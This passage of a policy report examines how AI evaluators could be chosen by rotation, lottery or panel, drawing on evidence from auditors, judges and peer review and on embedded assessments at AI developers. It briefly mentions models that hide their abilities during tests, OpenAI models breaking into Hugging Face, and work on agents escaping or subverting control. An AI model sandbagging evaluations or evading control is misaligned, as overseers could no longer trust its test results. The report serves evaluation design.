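The alternation mainly ensured that no bank was always under the lenient supervisor. It did not settle which threshold was right, and a strict finding might last only until the lenient supervisor's turn. It also let researchers compare the two supervisors fairly, because a bank changes slowly between inspections. A fair comparison is harder to get in AI, where an evaluator who takes over from another usually gets a different and more capable model.

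### Audit partners and audit firms

Lawmakers have tried rotating both individual auditors and audit firms. Since 2002, American law has required the partner who leads a company's audit to step aside after five years, but the firm can stay, and some have kept the same client for decades. The American audit regulator suggested mandatory rotation of firms in 2011 but dropped the idea after strong opposition from companies, auditors and members of Congress. In 2014, the European Union generally limited audit firms to ten years with a listed company, with extensions in some cases.

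The evidence on partners is mixed. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied how often Chinese auditors made companies correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more common in a new partner's first year, which is consistent with new partners noticing errors that their predecessors missed. They were also more common in the departing partner's last year. A new perspective can't explain that increase, but a partner who knows that a successor will soon read the files has a reason to be more thorough.

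Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found much weaker support for rotation in data from the American regulator. Audit quality did not decline the longer a partner stayed, and there was little sign of a benefit after a new one took over. Audit firms seem to plan these handovers carefully to avoid disruption. That may prevent mistakes, but it may also mean the newcomer starts with the predecessor's view of the client.

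Italy has required companies to change audit firms since the 1970s, and its rules offer a rare test of whether auditors behave differently when they hope to be reappointed. A firm served a three-year term that the client could renew twice, so a firm in its third term had no reappointment to hope for. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) found that auditors insisted on more cautious accounts in the third term, as one would expect if the hope of renewal had made them lenient before.

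Experience could produce a similar pattern, because an audit firm knows its client better in its seventh year than in its first. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* that the quality of Italian companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of audit firm than later. A rule that removes the hope of renewal also makes companies change firms more often, and audits may be weakest just after a change.

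Spain had a rotation rule for audit firms from 1988 to 1995. In *Does Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?*, Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera (2009) found no evidence that auditors were more willing, while the rule was in force, to warn that a client in financial trouble might not survive. A client would badly want its auditor to leave out such a warning. Spain repealed the rule before it had forced many changes, so the study is a better test of the threat of rotation than of rotation itself.

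Most of these studies infer the quality of an audit from the company's accounts, because nobody knows how many errors the auditors missed. Even with this indirect measure, large benefits from replacing auditors should have been easier to find. The results give some support to fixed terms without renewal, but little to the idea that a new auditor notices what the previous one overlooked.

### What a newcomer doesn't know

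Experience can matter a great deal in complicated cases. American bankruptcy courts assign judges at random, so new and experienced judges get comparable cases. *Financial Costs of Judicial Inexperience* (Iverson, Madsen and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,501 bankruptcies of publicly traded companies. Cases that went to judges in their first two years on the bench took 19% longer, legal and professional fees were 31% higher, and creditors recovered 21% less of what they were owed.

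New judges took about five days longer to rule on each motion. The extra time does not seem to have led to better decisions, since companies that restructured under experienced judges grew faster afterwards and were less likely to go bankrupt again within three years. New judges took about four years to become as fast as the most experienced ones. The difference was smaller in ordinary cases. Among more than 100,000 private business bankruptcies, those assigned to judges in their first year took 12% longer than those assigned to judges with over ten years' experience.

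Unlike these judges, who were new to judging, a rotated evaluator may be new only to the company. An expert who has tested five developers' models mainly has to learn how the sixth developer's systems work. Iverson and colleagues found that earlier business cases made judges faster but other bankruptcy cases did not, so the kind of experience matters. Inexperience would have its full effect if a rotation rule required more evaluators than the small existing pool could supply and beginners had to fill the gaps.

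A court can limit the harm from inexperience without giving up rotation or random assignment. Iverson and colleagues estimate that moving just 83 of the public companies' cases from judges with two years' experience or less to more experienced ones would have brought creditors another $16.8 billion. Wisconsin already keeps complex cases away from new judges for their first few months. An AI evaluator could similarly have new staff work on a smaller model, or alongside the person they will replace, before they take over.

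### How a developer could time its releases

With a published rota, a developer knows who will be on duty and when. If a lenient evaluator takes over in April, the developer can hold back a model that was ready in March. The restaurants in Florida could not do this, because inspectors came unannounced and mostly changed when an inspector retired or joined.

Suppose the same four evaluators, who clear 5%, 10%, 15% and 40% of the dangerous models they see, each serve for one quarter of the year in that order, and a model is equally likely to be ready in any quarter. A developer that can't wait faces an average clearance rate of 17.5%. A developer that can wait one quarter picks the more lenient of the current evaluator and the next. Depending on when the model is ready, it faces a rate of 10%, 15%, 40% or 40%, for an average of 26.3%. The table compares this fixed order with two kinds of random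 draw.

| How the evaluator is chosen | Developer can't wait | Can wait one quarter | Can wait three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, known in advance | 17.5% | 26.3% | 40% |
| New draw each quarter, announced when it begins | 17.5% | 23.1% | 30.5% |
| Draw after the developer submits the model | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

Choosing evaluators in random order helps, but a developer that sees who was drawn before it submits its model can still wait for a more favorable evaluator. Shuffling the evaluators so that each serves one quarter a year doesn't fix this, since after three quarters everyone knows who is left. The draw has to come after the developer's submission is final.

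Waiting a quarter would badly hurt a company racing to release the best model. If developers could delay by at most two weeks, only models nearly ready at a handover could benefit, and reviewers in the fixed order would clear 18.8% of dangerous models instead of 17.5%. Timing is therefore a modest problem for major releases. It could be a larger problem for reviews of a company's internal practices, which the company may be able to postpone with little harm to itself.

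A predictable review date can help the developer even if the evaluator never changes. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that a company could use the time before a scheduled review to select documents or influence staff behavior. They discuss unannounced spot checks, which international nuclear inspectors and food inspectors already use. These would be harder to host at AI companies, because outsiders need vetting, equipment and supervision before they can see sensitive systems. A company could do most of that preparation once, well before anyone picks the date.

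### Evaluators inside AI companies

Rotation has become a practical question in AI since evaluators started working inside developers' offices. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators' visit grew from a planned two days to six. They had to examine about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, which cost roughly $400,000, but the agents were often unreliable. Separately, METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring.

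The arrangements grew after Anthropic and OpenAI both promised employee-like access in September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic would make this access permanent. The METR team that started there in October has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors.

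| Company | Evaluators | Time inside |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | METR (one person) | Three weeks |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | Six days |
| OpenAI, reported October 2026 | METR and Redwood Research (one person each) | Three weeks |
| Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR (six people) | Ongoing access promised |
| OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Apollo Research (six people) | Four months |
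| OpenAI, from December 2026 | Transluce | Six weeks |

OpenAI's programme is more restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports AI safety researchers' complaints that the programme falls far short of what the company had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

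Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should be present continuously. A developer's internal models, permissions and monitoring keep changing, so a finding from March may be out of date by June. Evaluators who stay can follow those changes, check whether a fix still works and investigate an incident without first negotiating access. They also learn how the company's systems fit together. METR said one weakness it found at Anthropic would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

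Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may come to like them, adopt their assumptions or hope to work for the company. To reduce this risk, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could rotate between successive reviews, or wait before taking a job with a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. American law already makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before they accept pay from a bank they supervised. But Charnock and colleagues point out that rotation reduces continuity and requires enough evaluators. Where there are too few, they suggest that staff from the evaluators' organisation who work outside the company periodically review the findings.

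An organisation can maintain a continuous presence while rotating its people. If METR replaced one of its six people at Anthropic every two months, each would stay for a year, and five of the six would always have been there for at least two months. The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, which would let one stay while the other is replaced.

Staggered replacement would lose little knowledge, but the evidence from audit partners suggests it might not achieve much either. The Florida results suggest that new inspectors lose some of their extra attention by the second visit, although the comparison is weak because a kitchen changes little between visits, while an AI company's models change every few months. The stronger reason to replace reviewers is that it makes friendships and job offers less likely to influence their reports. Cooling-off periods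 address job offers more directly, and OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessments includes them.

Rotation also exposes a developer's trade secrets to more people. A team of six that changes completely every year would expose the secrets to 30 people over five years. This gives the developer a fair reason to vet each replacement, but vetting also gives it another chance to influence who reviews it. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. As with a lottery, a right to reject people without giving a reason would favour the company. The evaluator should at least publish how many people the company rejected and why.

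Replacing individual reviewers also doesn't remove the hope of being invited back. Transluce takes no payment for its six-week pilot at OpenAI, but the two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, though the details are not final. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any extra access Transluce requests during the pilot. So an unpaid evaluator can still have something to lose by annoying its host. Transluce has reduced the problem by promising to report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Committing to the second assessment before the first report is published would reduce it further.

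METR's relationship with Anthropic is fairly long for such a young field. METR lists seven reviews or tests of the company's models, systems and risk reports between October 2025 and early November 2026, in addition to its embedded work that autumn. Familiarity may have made these reviews better, and nothing in the public record shows that it made them more lenient, but outsiders can't easily tell. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

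Only somebody with similar access could check how METR interpreted the unredacted file. A successor from another organisation would be well placed to do this, and could say publicly whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions before starting its own review. METR would know this in advance, much as the Chinese audit partners knew that a colleague would take over their clients.

Few organizations could serve as replacement reviewers. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a rule that swapped the two companies' evaluators could return METR to a company where it already works. Apollo's pilot focuses on whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, and Transluce's pilot examines the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, so neither could take over METR's work on the pace of AI research without learning a new subject. A successor could still reread one finished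 assessment in a few weeks, which would take far fewer staff than replacing METR.

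## Deciding by panel

If a second organisation reread the evidence behind one of METR's assessments, two reviewers would have judged the same case. A panel has several reviewers judge every case and uses a rule to combine their views. Lotteries and rotation mainly limit a party's influence over its reviewer, but a panel can also catch honest mistakes, because one member may notice what another missed. How many it catches depends on how often members make the same mistake and how many must object before their objections have any effect.

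### What a majority vote adds

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. His jury theorem assumes that each voter is right with the same probability *p*, that *p* is above one half, and that the voters' mistakes are independent. A majority of three is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has a probability of

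*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

A majority vote of three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such reviewers the figure would be 94.2%, and with nine, 98.0%.

Much of this gain disappears if the reviewers share judgements. Suppose that half of the time all three effectively make one judgement, perhaps because they rely on the same set of questions, and that this judgement is also right 80% of the time. The majority is then right in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 89.6%, or 84.8%, of cases. Adding members cannot raise the figure above 90%, because the panel is still right only 80% of the time when its members share a judgement.

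In this example, the correlation between any two reviewers' mistakes is 0.5. Theorists often model dependence instead as the influence of an opinion leader whom voters sometimes follow. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates that model into covariance and correlation, so results about one kind of dependence can be applied to the other.

Correlated mistakes matter most when a panel is unanimous. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. When the hidden variable that determined whether each adviser was right had a correlation of 0.2 between advisers, all 14 were wrong on about one question in 2,000. At a correlation of 0.5, they were all wrong on about one in 67.

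The theorem also implies that a majority vote is less accurate than a single reviewer when each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of three reviewers would recognise a particular kind of dangerous model only 40% of the time, a majority would recognise it 35% of the time. This could happen with models that hide their abilities during tests, even if the reviewers are right about most other models.

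A panel's accuracy also depends on its members' average skill and on how that skill is distributed. *More, better or different?* (2024) describes a result by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding about juries with a given average skill. Three jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach the right verdict 78.4% of the time. The paper notes that a jury with the same average does best if two members are always right and the third is right only 10% of the time, since the two can always outvote the third.

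An AI evaluation panel is more likely to have one strong reviewer than two. If a specialist who is right 95% of the time sits with two generalists who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 89% of the time, because the generalists sometimes wrongly outvote the specialist. Giving more weight to the votes of more skilled members would fix this. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) finds that large groups of independent voters are unlikely to satisfy the theorem's conditions unless votes are weighted by competence. With the best weights, the specialist would decide every case alone. But nobody has a long enough record of AI evaluators' verdicts to calculate these weights.

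### How many objections should count

An overall accuracy figure combines two different errors, clearing a dangerous model and objecting to a safe one. The table assumes each of three reviewers misses 20% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. The last column also assumes, as before, that the three share one judgement half of the time.

| Rule | False alarms | Dangerous models cleared | Cleared if half of judgements are shared |
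|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of three can object | 27.1% | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| Two of three must object | 2.8% | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| All three must object | 0.1% | 48.8% | 34.4% |

If the panel objects whenever any one of its three reviewers does, it misses almost nothing when the reviewers judge independently, but misses are 13 times as common when they share judgements. A developer that shops for an evaluator needs only one favourable review, which has the same effect as requiring all three reviewers to object.

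If 20 of 100 models are dangerous, three independent reviewers under the any-one rule would clear an average of 0.2 dangerous models and object to 22 safe ones. Under majority rule, they would clear about 2 dangerous models and object to about 2 safe ones. The any-one rule is better only if a false clearance is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would consider it that bad for a model that could help make a biological weapon, but fewer would for a model that sometimes falsifies data.

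Economists have studied the same choice in companies. *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) compares a hierarchy, in which two people must both approve a project, with a polyarchy, in which either can approve it alone. If each person approves a project with probability *p*, the hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). Hierarchies therefore reject more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones. Two of the reviewers in the table would clear 4% of dangerous models and 81% of safe ones if both had to approve, and 36% of dangerous models and 99% of safe ones if either could. Which is better depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm they do.

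Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, add that an organisation's structure affects the mistakes its members make as well as how those mistakes add up. Their later paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), weighs the gains from more evaluation against its cost. The gains shrink quickly. Under the any-one rule, the share of dangerous models cleared falls by 16 percentage points with a second independent reviewer and by only 3.2 more with a third, while each adds 8 or 9 points to the false-alarm rate.

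All these figures assume that reviewers vote according to their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed why they might not if the verdict has to be unanimous. A juror's vote changes the result only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may therefore vote to convict too, reasoning that if all the others did, they must have seen strong evidence of guilt. In their model, a unanimity rule can make it likely both that innocent defendants are convicted and that guilty ones are acquitted, and a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

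The any-one rule has the same weakness, because clearing a model takes a unanimous vote. If 20% of models are dangerous, a reviewer whose own tests look worrying should put the chance of danger at two thirds. But the reviewer's objection changes the outcome only if the other two have both cleared the model, and if they voted honestly, the chance of danger is then 9%. A reviewer who considers a false clearance less than ten times as bad as a false alarm would therefore not object. If everyone reasoned this way, clearances would no longer be evidence of safety and objecting would make sense again, so in theory reviewers suppress some of their doubts but not all. An evaluator that publishes its findings under its own name has less reason to suppress them.

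### Judges who sit together

Federal appeals courts in the United States usually decide cases in panels of three randomly assigned judges. In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004) examined 14,874 votes in 4,958 published decisions, in politically contested areas such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental regulation. They classed each vote as liberal or conservative, and used the appointing president's party as a rough measure of each judge's politics.

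The table shows how often judges voted for the liberal side, leaving out three areas where party made little or no difference.

| Judge | With two Republican appointees | With one of each | With two Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican appointee | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| Democratic appointee | 45% | 51% | 63% |

A Republican appointee who sat with two Democratic appointees voted much like a Democratic appointee who sat with two Republican ones. On average, the party of a judge's colleagues predicted the judge's vote about as well as the judge's own party did.

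Across all the areas, panels of three Democratic appointees reached a liberal result 61% of the time and panels of three Republican appointees 34% of the time. If judges had voted independently at their party's average rate, majority voting would have produced roughly 51% and 32%. Like-minded judges therefore seem to have pushed each other further, at least on the Democratic side. One member from the other party, though outnumbered, reduced the share of liberal results from 61% to 50% on mostly Democratic panels and raised it from 34% to 39% on mostly Republican ones.

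Sunstein and colleagues offer three explanations. A lone judge may go along with the others because a dissent is not worth the trouble. People who already agree tend to become more extreme as they talk. A lone judge can also act as a whistleblower by pointing out that the majority is about to ignore the law. Readers can't tell from the votes whether a judge who went along was persuaded or gave in. The difference matters a great deal for accuracy, because a judge persuaded by a better argument improves the decision, while one who gives in leaves the panel with fewer independent votes than it appears to have.

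These effects do not appear in every kind of case. In criminal appeals, claims that the government had taken private property, and challenges to Congress's power over commerce, judges from the two parties voted similarly. In abortion and death penalty cases they voted differently, but their colleagues had no clear influence on them. *Deliberation and strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals* found that panel effects also depend on the preferences of the whole court, so judges seem to respond to judges outside their panel as well.

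Colleagues' backgrounds affect judges' votes in other ways too. Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010), in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, compared closely matched cases and found that men were more likely to side with the plaintiff in sex discrimination suits if a woman sat on the panel. Miller and Curry, in *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals*, found that judges who sat with a specialist in an area of law were especially likely to vote in line with that specialist's ideology. Likewise, if METR sat on a panel with two generalists, the generalists might adopt METR's view of automated AI research.

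### Two committees for the same paper

Court studies show that panel members influence each other, but they do not show whether another panel would have reached the same decision. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested this for peer review in 2014 and 2021, each time by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Each committee usually had at least three reviewers and an area chair who recommended a decision. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, in which the committees did not know when another committee was reviewing the same paper.

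| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 50% | 50.6% |

The 2021 figure slightly understates disagreement between the committees, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without them, disagreement rises to 26.6%. But many papers were borderline. If a near miss with one committee counts as agreement, disagreement among the 882 papers falls to 16.0%.

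Discussion barely increased agreement between the two committees. The correlation between their average scores rose from 0.575 before reviewers discussed the papers to 0.586 afterwards. For 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, so either decision would have looked clear on its own.

The committees agreed even less on rare judgements. If the 2021 conference had accepted only the papers that committees picked for special presentations, about 3% of the total, the other committee would have turned down 89% of them. Reviewers could also flag papers for possible ethical problems. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only 3 of the same papers. This flagging may be the closest parallel to AI evaluation, since the reviewers were looking for uncommon dangers without a settled idea of what counted as one. Accepting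 a flag from either committee would have covered 42 papers, nearly twice as many as one committee found, though nobody established how many flags were justified.

After adjusting for how harshly each reviewer marked, Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. They warn that consistent decisions need not be correct, since two committees that judged papers by counting references would agree perfectly. Scores correlated significantly with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones, so the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. Evaluators may agree more often about whether a model can carry out a particular attack than reviewers do about whether research is interesting, but they still have to judge how much the attack matters.

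### Two firms for one audit

Joint audits, in which at least two firms examine the same company's accounts, offer evidence on what a second reviewer costs. H2A's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* explains that the firms plan the work together, divide it, check each other's parts and sign a single report. France and Denmark both introduced joint audits in the 1930s after financial scandals. France still requires them, while Denmark made them voluntary for listed companies in 2005.

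*Consequences of the abandonment of mandatory joint audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) studied listed non-financial Danish companies from 2002 to 2010. It found that joint audits cost more but had no significant link with abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that neither cash payments nor normal business explains. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers have manipulated the accounts. *From joint to single audits* also found no difference in accruals between Danish companies audited by one large firm and those audited jointly by a large firm and another firm. Most finance chiefs in its survey saw no difference in audit quality either, though they had an interest in lower fees.

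French evidence is more favourable. *Mandated joint audits* (Biswas, Lont and colleagues, 2026) compared companies across Europe and found that French ones paid higher fees but had lower audit risk, meaning a lower chance that the auditors approved accounts with serious errors. The study also used a second sign of audit quality, auditors' warnings that a company might not survive, and concluded that the extra fees paid for extra work. But France differs from other countries in many ways besides its audit rules, so Denmark's change of law is a somewhat better test.

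According to *Joint Audit*, a briefing by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), large French companies paid 10% to 28% more for audits in 2017 than British ones did, except among the very largest. Joint audits cost far less than double because the firms share the work. Sharing may also explain why quality hardly changed in Denmark. If each firm audits half of the accounts and only skims the other half, most items still get only one proper examination. The firms also sign a single report, which hides any disagreement from investors.

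Joint audits may still limit concentration. After Denmark dropped the requirement, the four largest audit firms gained market share in Lesage and colleagues' sample. Other trends may have contributed, but a company that needs two auditors has more reason to hire a smaller one. In AI, a rule that paired an established evaluator with a newer one could give the newcomer experience it can't otherwise get. The pairing would add a real check only once the newcomer could run its own tests.

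### What makes a second judgement useful

Panel members should write down their judgements before they hear anyone else's, because otherwise nobody can tell whether they agreed or conformed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* used a simple version of this method. Two analysts separately compared most evaluations with each reporting criterion and recorded their reasons. The paper's three researchers then met to settle the differences, and voted in the few cases where they still disagreed. Before finalising the results, they sent them to the companies and considered any objections. A panel of AI evaluators could do the same and publish the first judgements with the final one, so that readers could see who had changed position and why.

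Separate judgements add little if everybody uses the same method. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) scored 2,160 attempts by AI agents at simulated tasks, such as cancelling a reservation. The benchmark's own scoring and an AI judge, which developers often use interchangeably, gave the same verdict on only 56.2% of attempts. The AI judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, so someone who ran it twice would have felt very sure of the result. A panel's organiser should therefore prefer members with different tests, tools and graders, even if they argue more.

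The reviewed party should also have no seat on the panel. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), models from four companies judged each other's answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from third place to second when it was the only judge of its own answers, but removing any one judge from the full panel did not change the ranking. The estimated favouritism was about 10 percentage points, although the margin of error included zero.

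Keeping the developer off the panel is not enough if the developer chooses every member. *When consensus acquits* argues that unanimity can be a warning sign when someone may have captured the judges, because an honest panel with clear evidence and a captured panel both vote unanimously. It gives the example of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

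Using the earlier figures, suppose honest panel members miss 20% of dangerous AI models and object to 10% of safe ones, while a captured panel of three always clears the model unanimously. If there is a 10% chance that the panel is captured, a unanimous clearance is still more reassuring than a two-to-one clearance. If the chance is above about 32%, the divided vote is more reassuring, because it shows that the panel was honest. A developer with nothing to hide would therefore gain from letting someone else choose the members.

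Dissent is useful to outsiders only if they can read it. METR has shown that an evaluator can disagree publicly with a developer that gives it access. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim. This criticism did not imply that the risk was high, but readers could see from it which part of the case to doubt. METR (2026) published its original review, an updated version written after Anthropic planned changes to the report, and an account of the differences. Readers can therefore judge whether METR changed its view for good reasons, which they usually can't do with a court panel or a joint audit.

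### AI reviews with more than one evaluator

Most AI reviews that involve several evaluators divide the work among them rather than provide second opinions. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, and let the teams use their own methods. Only one outside team was likely to catch a mistake about laboratory planning, though a long list of testers can make such a review look like a panel. Evaluators also tend to keep the same roles. Apollo Research assessed deception and sabotage again for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, according to its *Scheming research*.

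The outside evaluators of OpenAI's o3 may have overlapped more. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo and the security firm Pattern Labs as "an additional layer of validation" for key risks. The two institutes both test for biological and hacking risks, so they could have provided second opinions on the same questions. To do that, they would have had to run separate tests and reach their conclusions before discussing them, and OpenAI didn't say in its answer whether they did.

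The embedded assessors that OpenAI announced in November 2026 mostly have separate subjects as well. NPR reports that some of the work concerns preventing bad behaviour in models, and some concerns catching it. Two of the projects have similar subjects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers four areas, including whether evaluations can bring out attempts to subvert human control, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. If both looked at the same evaluations and wrote separate reports, readers would have two outside judgements on an important question.

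All four assessors depend on conditions that OpenAI has agreed to, so they may still share blind spots. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Having four assessors instead of one would therefore not help catch a warning that appeared only in Slack. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI had also set the general agenda. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly what limited its work, which would help readers notice a gap that all the assessors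 share.

Anthropic's evaluators have different specialities, which suggests that they too divide the work, although Accenture's broad assignment could overlap with METR's. METR and Redwood Research examined the same evidence when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but they worked as one team, so their agreement does not count as two independent findings.

Developers' own analyses sometimes receive second opinions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic's internal stress-testing team reviewed the same argument, and both reviewers accepted the conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning. Of the three groups that considered the question, two worked for Anthropic, and all three relied on information that Anthropic had gathered.

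In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, which is closer to a real second opinion because each company applied its own methods to models that the other had already tested. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic said this was valuable because no single research team could explore every useful evaluation. One finding was that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than a Claude model, so the companies did not simply judge their competitor harshly. But rivals can also share interests, such as avoiding regulation, and a company that gives a harsh review can expect one in return.

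For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR alone assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. Using one evaluator instead of a panel made the companies easier to compare, but any flaw in METR's approach could affect all four assessments.

Developers rarely promise to let outsiders repeat their tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety policy 10% for third-party replication because the policy mentioned using outside evaluators where their expertise was needed but didn't mention having them repeat evaluations. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can already request an outside review of the company's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi notes that the Trust did not request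 one for the August 2026 report and recommends that it do so next time.

### Cost, delay and secrecy

A panel of AI evaluators would probably cost proportionally more than a joint audit if its members worked independently. French companies can keep the extra cost of a joint audit to 10% or 28% because their auditors divide the work, whereas independent evaluators would each have to do all of it. In the Hugging Face investigation, a separate second team would have had to pay for its own AI agents, which cost the first team about $400,000. People are the scarcest resource, so if every review of deception needed three capable organisations, the field could complete far fewer reviews, and weaker panel members might outvote the best one.

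A panel of three need not take three times as long as a single evaluator, because its members can work at the same time, but it has to wait for the slowest. If each member independently has a 20% chance of finishing late, there is a 49% chance that at least one will. The panel could decide without the late member, but a developer could then weaken a strict member's influence by delaying that member's access.

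More people would also see sensitive material. Three teams the size of Apollo's at OpenAI would make 18 people. If each organisation has a 2% risk of a leak, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak rises from 2% with one team to nearly 6% with three. Anthropic says some information relevant to its models' safety could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of training. Showing each member a different part would reduce the exposure, but they would no longer be judging the same case. A better compromise is to let one team run the most sensitive tests and give the others its records in a secure room. The other teams could check how the first team interpreted the results, but not whether it had got the best performance out of the model.

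A panel can also save work by starting with two evaluators and calling in a third only if they disagree. This gives the same results as a majority vote of three. With the error rates used above and 20% of models dangerous, two independent evaluators would disagree on 21% of models, so a review would need an average of 2.2 evaluators instead of 3. The third should see the evidence but not the first two votes, or it may side with the more famous evaluator.

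## Who would pick the evaluator under AI laws and proposals

Lotteries, rotation and panels all require someone other than the developer to choose the evaluators, or at least to set the rules for choosing them. Recent rules in Illinois, California and the European Union set out in some detail who may review a developer and which conflicts of interest disqualify a reviewer, but they let the developer choose the reviewer.

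### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state to impose safety duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an annual independent audit. The Act's audit rule applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. Audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets these conditions, whichever is later.

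Each developer "shall annually retain a third party", so it chooses and pays its own auditor. No state body licenses auditors or approves the choice. The auditor must show competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit clause has no provision for random selection, a limit on how long an auditor may stay, or a second auditor.

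The audit also covers less than a test of a model's capabilities would. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act, above all whether it published and followed a safety framework. That framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the Act doesn't say which third parties or how many. A developer whose framework names one lenient evaluator for biology could pass its audit by using that evaluator.

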